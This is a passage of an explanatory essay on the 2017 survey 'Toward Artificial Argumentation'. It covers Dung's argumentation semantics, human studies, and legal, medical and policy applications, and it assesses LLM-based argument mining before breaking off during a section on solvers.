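# The survey "Towards Artificial Argumentation" (Atkinson and co-authors, 2017)

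## What is the survey, and how does it say a machine can weigh arguments?

Computational argumentation is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how machines can build, compare, exchange and evaluate arguments. Much of it goes back to Phan Minh Dung, a computer scientist then working in Bangkok. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, showed that a very spare structure, a set of arguments plus a record of which attacks which, could reproduce several existing logics for reasoning with exceptions. Two decades later Atkinson, Baroni and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Artificial Argumentation*, surveyed what had grown out of this and neighbouring work. The survey fills pages 25 to 36 of AI Magazine, volume 38, number 3. (The magazine printed "Toward"; the authors' manuscript has "Towards", and some later papers cite it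 that way.)

The nine authors worked in Britain, Italy, the Netherlands, Germany, France and Argentina. They are listed alphabetically, so Katie Atkinson's name coming first doesn't show that she led the work. Atkinson is a professor of computer science at the University of Liverpool. She has worked on artificial intelligence for over twenty years, mainly on models of argument and on AI and law. She was president of the International Association for AI and Law in 2016–2017 and now co-edits the journal Artificial Intelligence and Law, according to the University of Liverpool's profile page *Katie Atkinson*.

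"Towards Artificial Argumentation" aimed to show how far research had come towards making argumentation technology "a mature and widespread reality". It also cautioned that capturing the human ability to argue might be as hard as developing AI in general.

"Towards Artificial Argumentation" starts from the problem that an intelligent system has to work with incomplete and inconsistent information. Classical logic handles both badly, because anything follows from a contradiction and adding premises never removes a proved conclusion. In everyday reasoning, new information can remove a conclusion as well as add one, and logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic. Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Reasoning on conflicting information*. Alice said yesterday that she would be at the library today, so we conclude that we can find her there. Then John reports that she fell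 ill this morning, and we withdraw the conclusion. When we learn that John is a notorious liar who makes up stories about Alice, we accept the conclusion again. Researchers in argumentation propose keeping all the conflicting information, turning it into arguments, and working out which of them to accept.

### Five layers

Atkinson and colleagues divide the subject into five layers: structural, relational, dialogical, assessment and rhetorical. They treat these layers as building blocks. A system may use only some of them, and the boundaries between them are not always clear.

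The structural layer concerns what an argument is made of. Suppose a system has a knowledge base, a set of logical formulas that it treats as information. An argument can then be a pair (Φ, α), where the support Φ is a subset of those formulas and the claim α is a formula that Φ logically entails. A medical system might hold that the patient has hypertension, that diuretics are suitable for this patient, and that anyone with hypertension for whom diuretics are suitable should get them. Those three formulas are the support, and "prescribe diuretics" is the claim. *Non-monotonic Reasoning in Deductive Argumentation* (2018) handles a case like this in classical logic, with the suitability of each drug as an explicit premise that a counterargument can attack.

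Other formalisms build arguments by applying rules, some of which are defeasible, meaning they normally hold but allow exceptions. Each argument is a tree with the premises as its leaves, the claim as its root, and branches that show which rule links each step to the next. In Alice's case, the leaf is her statement yesterday that she would go to the library, the rule is that people usually go where they say they will, and the root is the claim that she is there. The best-known systems of this type are ASPIC+, assumption-based argumentation and defeasible logic programming.

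People who type their opinions into a website do not write them as formulas. For these arguments, the survey points to argumentation schemes, which are stereotyped patterns of reasoning, each with a list of critical questions that can challenge it. A retrospective that adds "25 years later" to the title of Dung's paper, *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, gives witness testimony as an example. The premise is that a witness says P, the conclusion is that P is true, and one critical question is whether the witness might be mistaken. John's report about Alice fits this pattern, and his reputation as a liar suggests another critical question, whether the witness is lying.

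The relational layer deals with the relations between arguments. One argument can be part of another, as when a long proof contains a shorter one. It can attack another by contradicting its claim, or a premise or assumption on which it rests. It can also support another, as the word of a neighbour who also saw Alice ill in bed would support John's. The literature contains several rather different notions of support. A ranking can place one argument above another for its strength, its credibility or the value it promotes, so a doctor's word about Alice's health would outrank John's. Finding these relations is mechanical when a program has built the arguments from a knowledge base, but in ordinary prose it is as hard as finding the arguments themselves.

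In the dialogical layer, parties exchange arguments under rules. A dialogue game has a set of permitted moves and a protocol that determines who may make which move when. For example, one party claims that the suspect committed the crime, the other asks why, the first cites a witness, and the second asks whether the witness is mistaken. A strict protocol might allow only moves that present an argument attacking an earlier one. The rules also depend on the purpose of the exchange, so two parties negotiating a price need different rules from two investigating a question together.

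The rhetorical layer deals with persuading an audience. The survey gives the example of a politician who wants colleagues to vote for a tax increase and talks about investing in the future of the nation's children. A system meant to persuade needs this layer, unlike one that neutrally assembles arguments from a database. The goal of persuading may then influence every other choice in the system, including how strict a standard of acceptance to apply.

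### Which arguments stand

A machine weighs arguments in the assessment layer. "Towards Artificial Argumentation" says that the abstract theory of this layer had probably drawn more research than any other part of the field. Dung built that theory on an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". He imagines two people whose countries are at war. The first says that negotiation is impossible because the other's government does not recognise his. The second replies that his government does not recognise hers either. So far neither has won. The first then says that hers is a terrorist government, which would justify the refusal to recognise it. If the exchange stops there, he has had the last word.

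To turn this into something a program can compute, Dung strips the arguments of their content. An argumentation framework is just a set of arguments together with an attack relation between them, which one can draw as dots and arrows. The survey illustrates it with three medical arguments:

- A1: the patient has hypertension, so prescribe diuretics.
- A2: the patient has hypertension, so prescribe betablockers.
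- A3: the patient has emphysema, which is a contraindication for betablockers.

A1 and A2 attack each other, on the assumption that giving one treatment rules out giving the other. A3 attacks A2, and nothing attacks A3. The graph has the same shape as the one for Dung's quarrel between the two countries, with A3 in place of the remark about terrorism.

In this field, a semantics is a formal rule that picks out which sets of arguments a reasoner can accept together. These sets are called extensions. Dung's definitions build on one another. Let S be a set of arguments from the framework.

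- S is conflict-free if no argument in S attacks an argument in S.
- S defends an argument A if, for every argument B that attacks A, some argument in S attacks B.
- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- S is a complete extension if it is admissible and also contains every argument that it defends.
- The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension.
- A preferred extension is a maximal complete extension, one that no larger complete extension contains.
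- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

A set of arguments must at least be admissible, meaning that someone who holds them can answer every attack on them without contradicting themselves. A complete set must also include every argument it defends. A framework always has exactly one grounded extension, which may be empty, and at least one preferred extension, but it may have no stable extension. The simplest example is a framework whose only argument attacks itself. The empty set is then preferred but not stable, because it neither includes nor attacks that argument.

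A set of three arguments has eight subsets. {A1, A2}, {A2, A3} and the full set each contain an attack, which rules them out. Anthony Hunter, who co-wrote the survey, assessed the other five for this same example in *Measuring Inconsistency in Argument Graphs* (2017), with the results below. The reasons follow from the definitions.

| Set | Admissible | Complete | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
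| {} | yes | no | defends A3, which nothing attacks, but omits it |
| {A1} | yes | no | answers A2, but also omits A3 |
| {A2} | no | no | has no answer to A3 |
| {A3} | yes | no | defends A1 by attacking A2, but omits A1 |
| {A1, A3} | yes | yes | contains everything it defends |

The only complete extension is {A1, A3}. It is therefore both the smallest and the largest, so it is grounded and preferred, and since it attacks A2 it is stable as well. All the semantics agree: prescribe diuretics. A program can get to the grounded extension without listing subsets. It starts from the empty set and accepts whatever nothing attacks, here A3. It then adds whatever the accepted arguments defend, here A1, and stops when a round adds nothing new. (For some of the other semantics the computation can become very expensive on large graphs.)

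Without A3, the patient has no emphysema. A1 and A2 still attack each other, so each defends itself against the other. The sets {}, {A1} and {A2} are complete. The grounded extension is the smallest of these, the empty set, and there are two preferred extensions, {A1} and {A2}. Dung discusses the same structure under the name "Nixon diamond", where one argument is that Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and the other is that he was not a pacifist because he was a Republican.

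This is the difference between sceptical and credulous acceptance. A sceptical reasoner who follows the grounded extension accepts neither prescription, because each faces an objection that nothing else defeats. A credulous reasoner can accept either prescription, but not both together. A doctor who must treat a patient now probably has to be credulous in this sense, while a court deciding whether to convict has reason to be sceptical.

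A middle position is to accept only the arguments that belong to every preferred extension. In this example that again accepts none, but in general it can accept more than the grounded extension does. Atkinson and colleagues point out that accepting arguments is only the most basic step, since an agent ultimately needs to judge statements, and several arguments may support the same one. A1 and A2 both imply that the patient should get some drug, so that conclusion follows from whichever preferred extension the doctor picks, but not from the grounded extension.

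### Is attack enough?

Everything above depends on the arrows alone, so it cannot distinguish a weak argument from a strong one. With A3 gone, the graph is symmetrical, and it would stay so even if diuretics worked far better than betablockers. Atkinson and colleagues acknowledged this limit in the January 2017 manuscript: the assumption that acceptability depends only on attack, "while reasonable in many contexts, may not be universally applicable". The published article omits that sentence and instead describes two ways to include preferences.

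One way is to apply the ranking in the structural layer, before the abstract graph is built, and leave Dung's frameworks unchanged. The system compares the two conflicting arguments and draws an arrow only for an attack that succeeds under the ranking. If the doctor ranks diuretics higher, the system draws no arrow from A2 to A1, so A1 attacks A2 unopposed and even the sceptical reasoner accepts A1. The other way is to add a ranking to the abstract graph itself, sometimes along with a relation of support. Value-based frameworks, in which an audience's ranking of values decides which attacks succeed, take this second approach.

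The results are the same for two rival drugs but can differ for A3. Suppose someone ranks the argument for betablockers above the argument about emphysema. If the ranking cancels attacks from lower-ranked arguments, A3 no longer counts against A2, and the system may accept both the prescription and the contraindication. A method that looks inside the arguments can instead treat A3 as an objection to a premise of A2, which should stand whatever the ranking. So the objection is right about the bare graph, but it is less serious for the theory as a whole, because the missing information can be used to decide which arrows to draw. The results then depend heavily on that decision, and Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, found that graphs drawn by researchers do not necessarily match how participants see the relations between the arguments.

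### Do people judge arguments this way?

According to the survey's abstract, robust systems should handle conflicting information in a way that "somehow emulates" how humans do it. In a study with 130 students at the University of Luxembourg, Guillaume and colleagues tested whether Dung's rules do this.

They compared grounded and preferred semantics with CF2, one of several semantics proposed since 1995. Pietro Baroni and Massimiliano Giacomin, who co-wrote the survey, had helped devise it. CF2 drops the requirement that accepted arguments defend themselves. It follows the arrows through the graph, and where arguments attack one another in a circle, it accepts as many of them as it can without a conflict, deletes whatever those attack, and moves on. If there are several ways to choose, an argument counts as accepted when every extension contains it, rejected when every extension attacks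 it, and undecided otherwise.

Each student saw one set of arguments in plain language, with one of three structures. In the simplest, C attacks B and B attacks A, as with Alice, John and John's reputation, and all three semantics accept C and A and reject B. In the second, C and D attack each other and both attack B, which attacks A. Grounded semantics leaves all four undecided, while preferred semantics and CF2 accept A and reject B, because B is rejected whether one accepts C or D. In the third, C attacks D, D attacks E, E attacks C, all three attack B, and B attacks A. Grounded and preferred semantics leave all five undecided, because defending any argument in the circle requires accepting another that conflicts with it. Only CF2 accepts A.

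The students first drew the attacks they saw between arguments. They then marked each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided, discussed it in groups of three to five, and answered again on their own. The chance level was 33%. Grounded semantics predicted 44.4% of the answers before the discussion and 49.2% after it, preferred semantics 57.8% and 68.0%, and CF2 59.6% and 72.4%.

The gap between grounded semantics and the other two is large. On the second structure, most students accepted A and rejected B, contrary to grounded semantics. CF2's 4.4-point lead over preferred semantics rests on little evidence. The two differ only on arguments A and B of the third structure, which 25 students judged using a single set of texts. Of those 50 final answers, 28 matched CF2, 6 matched preferred semantics and 16 matched neither. That difference of 22 answers, out of 500 in the whole experiment,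 accounts for the entire lead. The students also tended to see B's attack on A in that set as mutual, which the experimenters had not intended, and some may have gone along with their group.

A harder test gave a different ranking. Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, asked 61 students to hunt for treasure on an imaginary island whose inhabitants accused one another of lying. The students worked through twelve frameworks of up to eight arguments each, with the attacks drawn for them. Grounded semantics predicted 75.0% of final answers, about the same as CF2 (75.5%) and more than preferred semantics (68.4%). But grounded semantics left 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so anyone who ticked "undecided" at the first sign of doubt would agree with it almost perfectly. Among the 49 students whose answers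 were mostly coherent, 22 never departed coherently from the grounded prediction. For the other 27, CF2 did best, at 79.8% against 73.1% for grounded semantics. Cramer and Guillaume tentatively suggest that the harder task pushed more people into the simpler strategy.

If that is correct, there may be no single semantics that people follow, and the sceptical attitude is partly a way of saving effort. CF2's results are harder to reconcile with Dung's approach, because all four of his semantics require accepted arguments to defend themselves and CF2 does not. But on a framework with a circle of six arguments, the 27 students' answers on two arguments fitted preferred semantics better than CF2. Cramer and van der Torre (2019), in *SCF2*, have since proposed another semantics, designed to satisfy two principles of rational judgment that no earlier semantics satisfied together.

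## How did the applications in law, medicine and government work, and what became of them?

Law looked the most promising of the fields that Atkinson and colleagues reviewed. Lawyers argue as part of their job, courts write down their reasons, and legal arguments take fairly fixed forms, which makes them easier to model than everyday arguments. Atkinson and colleagues split a legal case into three steps. The court establishes the facts, decides which legal concepts those facts fall under, and then applies the rules.

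For the first step, researchers built "sense-making" systems, in which investigators lay out the evidence and the competing stories about it as arguments. For the last step, they used logics with defeasible rules and preferences, since legal rules have exceptions and sometimes conflict. The law supplies some of these preferences, such as the principle that a later statute overrides an earlier one. The two programs that Atkinson and colleagues call influential, Kevin Ashley's HYPO and its successor, Vincent Aleven's CATO, deal with the middle step.

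### Arguing from past cases

HYPO and CATO model how lawyers in common-law countries use earlier decisions. They describe a case by its factors, typical patterns of facts that each favour one side. Patterns that come in degrees, such as how well a company guarded a secret, are called dimensions.

CATO's subject was American trade secrets law, so take an invented dispute of that kind. A manufacturer sues a former partner for using its secret process. The partner had agreed not to disclose the process, which favours the manufacturer. But people outside the company already knew about it, which favours the partner. As *Before and after Dung*, a history of argumentation in AI and law, explains, programs in this tradition argue in three rounds:

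1. The manufacturer cites the most similar past case that went the way it wants, say one in which a partner had also agreed to keep quiet and lost.
2. The partner points out a difference (in that case, nobody outside knew the secret) or cites a similar case that went the other way.
3. The manufacturer looks for differences in the partner's case, perhaps that nobody there had promised anything, and plays down the difference raised against its own.

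CATO divides these rounds into eight kinds of move. The programs produced the arguments and left the user to judge which were convincing, so they had no counterpart to the assessment layer.

Later researchers rewrote precedents in a form that Dung's theory could handle. Each past case yields an argument from all the factors for the plaintiff, an argument from all the factors for the defendant, and a third argument, based on the court's decision, that one set of factors outweighs the other. The precedent then settles a new case that is at least as strong for the winning side as the old one, but not a case that has only some of the winner's factors.

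Dung's graphs also helped locate the point that decided a case. *Before and after Dung* describes a framework of 26 arguments drawn from seven property cases about wild animals. In one of them, Young v Hitchens, four arguments attack one another in a ring that can be resolved in two ways. Either the competition was unfair and Young had done enough to gain possession, or neither holds and Hitchens wins. These are two preferred extensions, like the two prescriptions for the patient without emphysema, but a judge has to choose between them. The court accepted a further argument, that ruling on unfair competition was not its business, which broke the ring in favour of Hitchens.

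### Did law firms adopt it?

Atkinson and colleagues admitted that nobody was using such systems in everyday legal practice in 2017. They blamed a conservative profession, hourly billing (which gives firms little reason to work faster) and the vast amount of commonsense knowledge a realistic system would need. They were still optimistic, because clients had begun to demand modern technology. They thought that if researchers could combine models of legal argument with argument mining (the automatic extraction of arguments from text), practical applications "could be well within reach".

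The best test of this forecast is a project that Atkinson's group ran with Weightmans, a large British law firm. Weightmans defends employers and their insurers against claims for hearing loss caused by noise at work. It receives about 5,000 new cases of this kind a year, and claims that are paid average around £3,700. *Noise induced hearing loss* (Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that shows the firm's case handlers whether there is a plausible argument for contesting a claim.

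The researchers built it from a 35-page guide, a checklist of 18 questions, a set of example cases and interviews with the firm's specialists. The result is an abstract dialectical framework, a graph of statements in which each statement has its own condition for being accepted. This one is a tree with 3 main issues, 20 intermediate statements and 14 basic factors at the bottom. "Breach of duty" is one of the intermediate statements. The program accepts it if the employer failed in any one of six ways:

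- it did not tell the employee of the risks
- it took no measures to reduce noise
- it did not identify protection zones
- it did not monitor employees' health
- it made no risk assessment
- it offered no relevant training

If none of these applies, the program defaults to finding no breach. A case handler answers questions about the basic factors, and the program works up the tree, showing which condition decided each statement. Because the tree contains no cycles, the grounded semantics is enough.

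Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues considered machine learning and argument mining for the core of the system and rejected both. A prediction without reasons was no use to clients who had to justify contesting a claim. Argument mining was unsuitable because the experts already knew every argument that worked in court and needed help only in seeing which ones applied to a given file. So the project that came closest to fulfilling the forecast did not use the combination on which the forecast depended. It also dealt with the shortage of commonsense knowledge by relying on someone at Weightmans to read the file and decide whether, say, the employer had really set up protection zones.

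Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues described the system as a feasibility study and wrote that it "has not been fielded". Weightmans had been more hopeful in an announcement probably from 2018, which said that the firm would link the program to software that extracts data from documents and expected the technology to be in use "by Autumn this year". In 2019, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and colleagues rebuilt the program on a commercial platform (*Realising ANGELIC Designs Using Logiak*). The new version gave fully correct results on the same test data, but it too was a proof of concept. Atkinson's 2025 magazine article *AI and law* described the work with Weightmans as "pilots". A more recent University of Liverpool page, *From a KTP project to transforming how the legal sector uses AI*, says the tools are "now being trialled in other areas of law". None of these accounts reports that the tools are in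 daily use, about a decade after the collaboration began.

A second Liverpool project did reach daily use. In 2016 Fletchers, a firm that represents victims of medical negligence, joined the university in a partnership to build a tool for screening new enquiries. According to Legal Futures' *Law firm AI project could provide lawyers with file summaries*, the project received £225,000 of public money, and the resulting system helps staff decide which cases to investigate and take on. Atkinson wrote in 2025 that staff used it every day and could assess in seconds whether a client had a strong case. The University of Liverpool's *AI and the law* says the system has saved tens of thousands of staff hours but doesn't give the calculation.

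It is much less clear that this tool uses a model of argument. According to the university's page, its team extracted legal knowledge from experts and turned it into software, which sounds like the Weightmans method. But in a Law Gazette article written with Atkinson, Noah Milton, who directed AI projects at Fletchers, calls the tool "a machine learning decision support system", in use since 2021 to filter out cases with a very low likelihood of being accepted. In the University of Liverpool's *Developing AI for the legal sector*, his colleague Dan Taylor similarly describes an algorithm that cross-references thousands of past decisions. Both articles are promotional, so their praise for the tool is open to doubt. But that is little reason to doubt that it uses machine learning, since the Law Gazette article also promotes models of argument, and Milton could easily have said the tool used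 one.

I therefore wouldn't count Fletchers as a success for argument models, at least until someone publishes how the tool works. But Fletchers is evidence against one of the survey's explanations.

The firm sought out this technology and had already spent a year with a multinational technology company before it turned to Liverpool, so conservatism was not the obstacle. Supplying the systems with legal knowledge seems to be the harder problem. Atkinson concedes in her 2025 article that systems built on explicit legal knowledge depend on close consultation with experts and "do not scale easily". In June, the University of Liverpool's *University and Carpenters Group partner on AI-powered case allocation innovation* (2026) announced the university's newest project, which combines several AI techniques to allocate cases within an insurance and legal services firm.

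### Prescriptions and clinical trials

Unlike the legal applications, a medical one was tested in a formal trial. In the 1990s John Fox's group in London built CAPSULE, a program that helps family doctors choose a drug. It weighs arguments for and against each option, such as the patient's past reactions, other drugs the patient takes, and cost. Walton, Gierl and colleagues (1997), in *Evaluation of computer support for prescribing (CAPSULE) using simulated cases*, tested it on 42 general practitioners in Oxfordshire. Each doctor prescribed for 36 simulated patients: 12 with only an alphabetical list of drugs, 12 with a short list ranked by the program, and 12 with the ranked list plus the program's reasons, which the doctor could open with one keystroke.

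| | Alphabetical list | Ranked list | Ranked list with reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cases in which the doctor ignored a cheaper, equally effective drug (median) | 50% | 36% | 35% |
| Agreement with an expert panel, out of 8 (median) | 6.0 | 6.8 | 6.7 |

The ranked list clearly improved prescribing, but adding reasons had no measurable effect. Of the 42 doctors, 17 never looked at the reasons, and only 5 of the 41 interviewed found them helpful. Atkinson and colleagues report the improvement but not the failure of the reasons to add to it, an important omission given that reasons are the main thing the field offers. An earlier pilot study had suggested that reasons did help, with doctors ignoring the cheaper drug in 20% of cases when they saw only the list and 12% when they also saw reasons.

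By mistake, the doctors in the trial did not see each set of cases equally often at each level of support, and the imbalance was worst for the version with reasons. Walton and colleagues concluded after further analysis that this had not biased the outcome. The agreement score is also a little circular, because the programmers had given CAPSULE 800 facts that let it reproduce the same panel's choices exactly, so a high score mostly shows that doctors follow a good list when they have one. The patients were simulated, so the trial doesn't show what would happen in a busy surgery.

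Anthony Hunter and the cancer specialist Matthew Williams developed a method for combining the results of many clinical trials when a treatment is better in some respects and worse in others. They explain it in *Aggregating Evidence about the Positive and Negative Effects of Treatments* (2016) with a small example that compares the contraceptive pill with no treatment, where a risk ratio below 1 means that the pill lowers the risk.

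| Evidence | Outcome | Risk ratio | Favours | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e1 | pregnancy | 0.05 | pill | 0.01 |
| e2 | ovarian cancer | 0.99 | pill | 0.07 |
| e3 | breast cancer | 1.04 | no treatment | 0.01 |
| e4 | deep vein thrombosis | 1.02 | no treatment | 0.05 |

The program first turns every combination of evidence that supports the same claim into an argument. That gives three arguments for the pill, from {e1}, {e2} and {e1, e2}, and three against it, from {e3}, {e4} and {e3, e4}. Arguments with opposite claims attack each other.

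The program then applies the preferences of a doctor or patient, which depend on both the kind of outcome and the size of the effect. If that person cares more about a large reduction in the risk of pregnancy than about a slight reduction in the risk of breast cancer or thrombosis, the arguments that use e1 attack all three arguments against the pill, and the program deletes the attacks in the other direction.

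Finally, the program adds objections to the quality of the evidence, which Hunter and Williams call meta-arguments. Here the objection is that e2's result is not statistically significant, because its p-value is above the usual limit of 0.05. This objection attacks the two arguments that rely on e2. Other objections might be that a trial was flawed or covered only a narrow class of patients.

The program then applies Dung's theory. Nothing attacks the objection or the argument from {e1}, so the grounded extension contains both. The argument from {e1} defeats all the opposing arguments, and the program concludes that the pill is better. If a patient feared thrombosis more than pregnancy, the key attacks would reverse, and the same evidence would favour no treatment. This seems to me the method's most attractive feature, because published guidelines also depend on such preferences but don't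 always state them.

Hunter and Williams applied the method to the evidence in three British guidelines, on glaucoma, hypertension and pre-eclampsia. In the pre-eclampsia guideline, heparin has a much better risk ratio than aspirin (0.26 against 0.83), but the heparin figure comes from non-randomised trials in narrow classes of patients, so it is open to objections that don't apply to the aspirin figure. They also used the method in a review of lung cancer treatments, published in a medical journal in 2015, which covered 27 regimens and over 200 items of evidence. They describe the result as finer-grained than the existing review by Cochrane, an organisation known for systematic reviews of medical evidence. This work shows that the method can handle real evidence, but not that patients do better when doctors use it.

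In 2017 Atkinson and colleagues reported that the method was being used in a review of brain cancer treatments, which Cochrane was to publish. The review does not seem to have appeared, though it could have come out under another description. Cochrane hosted a webinar on the method in October 2016.

### A supermarket or a play centre

Governments consult citizens about policy, but the replies are hard to use. Electronic petitions gather signatures. Debate-mapping websites such as Debategraph let people add points for and against, but impose no structure that a program could use to work out which points to accept. The European project IMPACT tried to do better with four linked tools for reconstructing arguments, consulting the public, displaying arguments and modelling policies.

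The consultation tool relies on argumentation schemes but hides them from the user. A proposal might rest on a scheme such as "in these circumstances, this action would have this effect, which promotes this value". By answering a few plain questions, a citizen can reject the account of the circumstances, the predicted effect or the value, and the program can identify which part of the argument the reply attacks. This work built on an earlier system, Parmenides, which was used to model debates on speed cameras and on whether Britain should ban fox hunting.

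To evaluate the replies, IMPACT used value-based argumentation frameworks, which add a set of values to Dung's graph and label each argument with the value it promotes. An audience is a ranking of the values. An attack succeeds for an audience unless that audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. The failed attacks are deleted, and Dung's semantics are applied to the remaining graph. The idea grew out of work on law, where it can explain how judges who accept the same arguments end up on opposite sides of a decision.

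Atkinson and colleagues give the example of a council deciding what to build on a plot of wasteland. They describe it only in words, so the formal version here is an illustration. Four arguments are enough:

- S: build a supermarket, because it will provide jobs (value: jobs).
- P: build a play centre, because it will bring people together (value: social interaction).
- F: the supermarket will not create jobs overall, because local shops will close (a factual claim).
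- R: a survey shows that the local shops would survive (a factual claim, invented to answer F).

S and P attack each other because the plot has room for only one of them. F attacks S, and R attacks F. The table lists the accepted arguments as each objection is added.

| Arguments put forward | Audience that ranks jobs first | Audience that ranks social interaction first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S, P | S | P |
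| S, P, F | F, P | F, P |
| S, P, F, R | R, S | R, P |

In the first row, the two audiences disagree, and neither is mistaken. F is the objection that the supermarket would not have its claimed effect. Valuing jobs highly does not answer that objection, so F's attack succeeds for every audience. Similarly, a ranking of treatments should not be able to cancel the emphysema warning. If F is unanswered, even the people who care most about jobs end up with the play centre because it is the only proposal left, so they would do well to ask for a third.

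If R and F contradict each other, no ranking of values can decide between them. Under the grounded semantics, the jobs-first audience then accepts nothing, while the other audience can still accept P because the attack from S fails for that audience anyway. *Before and after Dung* notes that most work on value-based argument therefore settles disputes of fact before building the framework. This is a serious limitation in real consultations, where residents and councils dispute facts at least as much as values. The original frameworks also included no reasons for preferring one value to another. Later extensions allow arguments about the ranking itself by letting an argument attack an attack.

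It is unclear whether any public body still uses IMPACT's tools or Parmenides. Atkinson and colleagues listed debates that people had modelled with them, but did not mention any government decision that resulted.

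## Which obstacles did the survey name, and how far have they been overcome?

Most of the systems in law and government relied on people, such as the case handlers at Weightmans, to supply the arguments. To argue without that help, a machine has to find arguments in ordinary text, work out which ones are acceptable, and take part in a conversation. Atkinson and colleagues described difficulties with all three tasks.

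### Getting arguments out of text

Argument mining has two stages. A program first finds the arguments in a text, including where each one begins and ends, and then works out how they relate. Atkinson and colleagues use an online debate about random breath tests for drivers. The first stage produces four arguments, shortened here (the labels have nothing to do with the hypertension example):

- A1: Random breath tests for drivers of public vehicles hardly invade privacy, because public safety is at stake.
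- A2: The same applies to other drivers, who are a major danger to people on the road.
- A3: Randomly testing employees is not an invasion of privacy.
- A4: Searching random people outside work, without suspicion of a crime, is very different, because it erodes civil liberties and sets a dangerous precedent.

In the second stage, the program records that A3 supports A1 and that A4 attacks A2. A3 and A4 respond to A1 and A2, rather than the reverse, because they come later in the debate.

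Even this small example requires interpretation. A2 mentions neither breath tests nor privacy, so a program has to fill those in from A1. Atkinson and colleagues concede that other readings are possible. A1 could be part of A2, since "the same applies" refers back to it, and A3 could be there to make A4 more persuasive. The choice of reading can change which arguments survive. If one person answers A4 and another refutes A1, A2 survives if it is separate from A1 but falls if A1 is part of it. Atkinson and colleagues wrote that the systems of 2017 could not yet deal with such questions.

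Those systems were mostly statistical classifiers, which learn from examples labelled by hand. Each new task needed its own labelled texts, written guidelines and at least two annotators, so that researchers could measure how far the annotators agreed. Atkinson and colleagues complained that this was one of the most time-consuming parts of the work. Chris Reed, who co-wrote the survey, heads the Centre for Argument Technology at the University of Dundee. According to an article about the centre in The Conversation, highly trained people need hours to analyse a few minutes of discussion.

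Large language models have eased this problem, because they can attempt a task from written instructions and a few examples. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 46 tasks drawn from 33 existing datasets. It scored most tasks with F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds, on a scale where 100 is perfect. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, did best when its instructions included four examples.

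| Skill | One of the tasks | GPT-4.1's average score for the skill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mining arguments | Does this statement attack or support that one? | 59.7 |
| Assessing perspectives | Is this claim for or against the proposal? | 66.4 |
| Assessing quality | Which of these two arguments is better? | 47.7 |
| Reasoning about arguments | Which fallacy does this argument commit? | 56.0 |

Replacing the examples with an instruction to think step by step lowered all four scores. GPT-4.1 also scored 86.5 for writing arguments, but that score measures how closely its text resembled a reference text, so it isn't comparable with the others.

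Finding where arguments begin and end was much harder. On a set of web discussions, the model Mistral-22b got the best score, 27.0, after training on labelled examples from the same set. It scored 16.7 when Ajjour and colleagues trained it on the other 45 tasks instead, and GPT-4.1 scored 21.2 with no extra training. Hand-labelled data therefore still helps, although models can now do the task to some extent without it.

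*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits the task into small steps, each with its own instructions to a language model. The system lists the argument's components (its premises and conclusions), picks out the main conclusion, and then identifies which components support or attack it. It repeats the last step for each component it finds, until it has a graph. On 42 short arguments from a textbook, it identified the main conclusion 92.5% of the time and got 80.6% of the relations right, counting only components it had found correctly.

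It did far worse on two standard datasets. The table compares its F1 scores with those of a system that Gaku Morio and colleagues published in 2022, before researchers turned to today's large language models for this work.

| | Student essays | Abstracts of clinical trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding components, 2022 system | 85.2 | 70.9 |
| Finding components, 2026 system | 33.0 | 59.7 |
| Finding links, 2022 system | 55.7 | 39.7 |
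| Finding links, 2026 system | 0.4 | 20.8 |
| Finding links, 2026 system given the correct components | 22.9 | 51.5 |

Atkinson and colleagues called the second stage, finding the links between components, "extremely complex". For language models, the first stage, finding the components themselves, now seems to be the bottleneck, at least on short texts. When Pirozelli and colleagues supplied the correct components for the clinical abstracts, the system found more links than the 2022 system had, though the comparison favors the newer system if the older one had to find the components itself.

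Part of the problem is that the scoring counts a component only if it matches the annotator's version exactly, so a system that starts one word late gets no credit for it or for any link attached to it. In the textbook arguments, the system often kept as one component what the annotator had split in two, with no change in meaning. The scores therefore reflect both real mistakes and the kind of ambiguity seen in the breath-test debate. But on the essays, the system did poorly even when given the correct components, so the scoring can't explain those results. Its graphs also varied considerably from one run to the next.

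Both evaluations used models that were no longer the strongest by late 2026 (Pirozelli and colleagues used GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini), so the best current models may well do better. But stronger models won't remove the disagreement over what counts as a correct answer. Pirozelli and colleagues still found annotated data scarce, and existing datasets label different things.

### Computing the answer

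Once a machine has a set of arguments and the attacks between them, it still has to work out which arguments to accept. The grounded extension is easy to compute, round by round. Atkinson and colleagues give the example of a much harder problem, deciding whether an argument belongs to every preferred extension.

Since preferred extensions are the maximal admissible sets, an argument A belongs to all of them exactly when every admissible set is a subset of an admissible set that contains A. In the hypertension example without emphysema, the argument for diuretics fails this test because the set containing only the argument for betablockers is admissible, and no admissible set contains both arguments. With a hundred arguments, there are more than 10³⁰ sets to consider.

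Roughly, a problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Deciding whether A belongs to at least one preferred extension is in NP, because a single admissible set containing A is enough to prove it. Deciding whether A belongs to every preferred extension has the form "for every S there is a T", and problems of that form make up the class Pi-2-P. This second problem is complete for Pi-2-P, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in that class, including every problem in NP.

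Atkinson and colleagues add that algorithms for such problems may need even more than exponential time, but this problem can be solved in exponential time. Each argument is in both S and T, in T only, or in neither, so a program can try every pair in roughly 3ⁿ steps for n arguments. That is still far too many steps for a hundred arguments.

Programs that do these computations are called solvers, and there are two main kinds. One kind translates the problem into logical satisfiability, or SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false makes a formula true. For the original three medical arguments, let each variable mean "this argument is in the set". The conditions for an admissible set are then:

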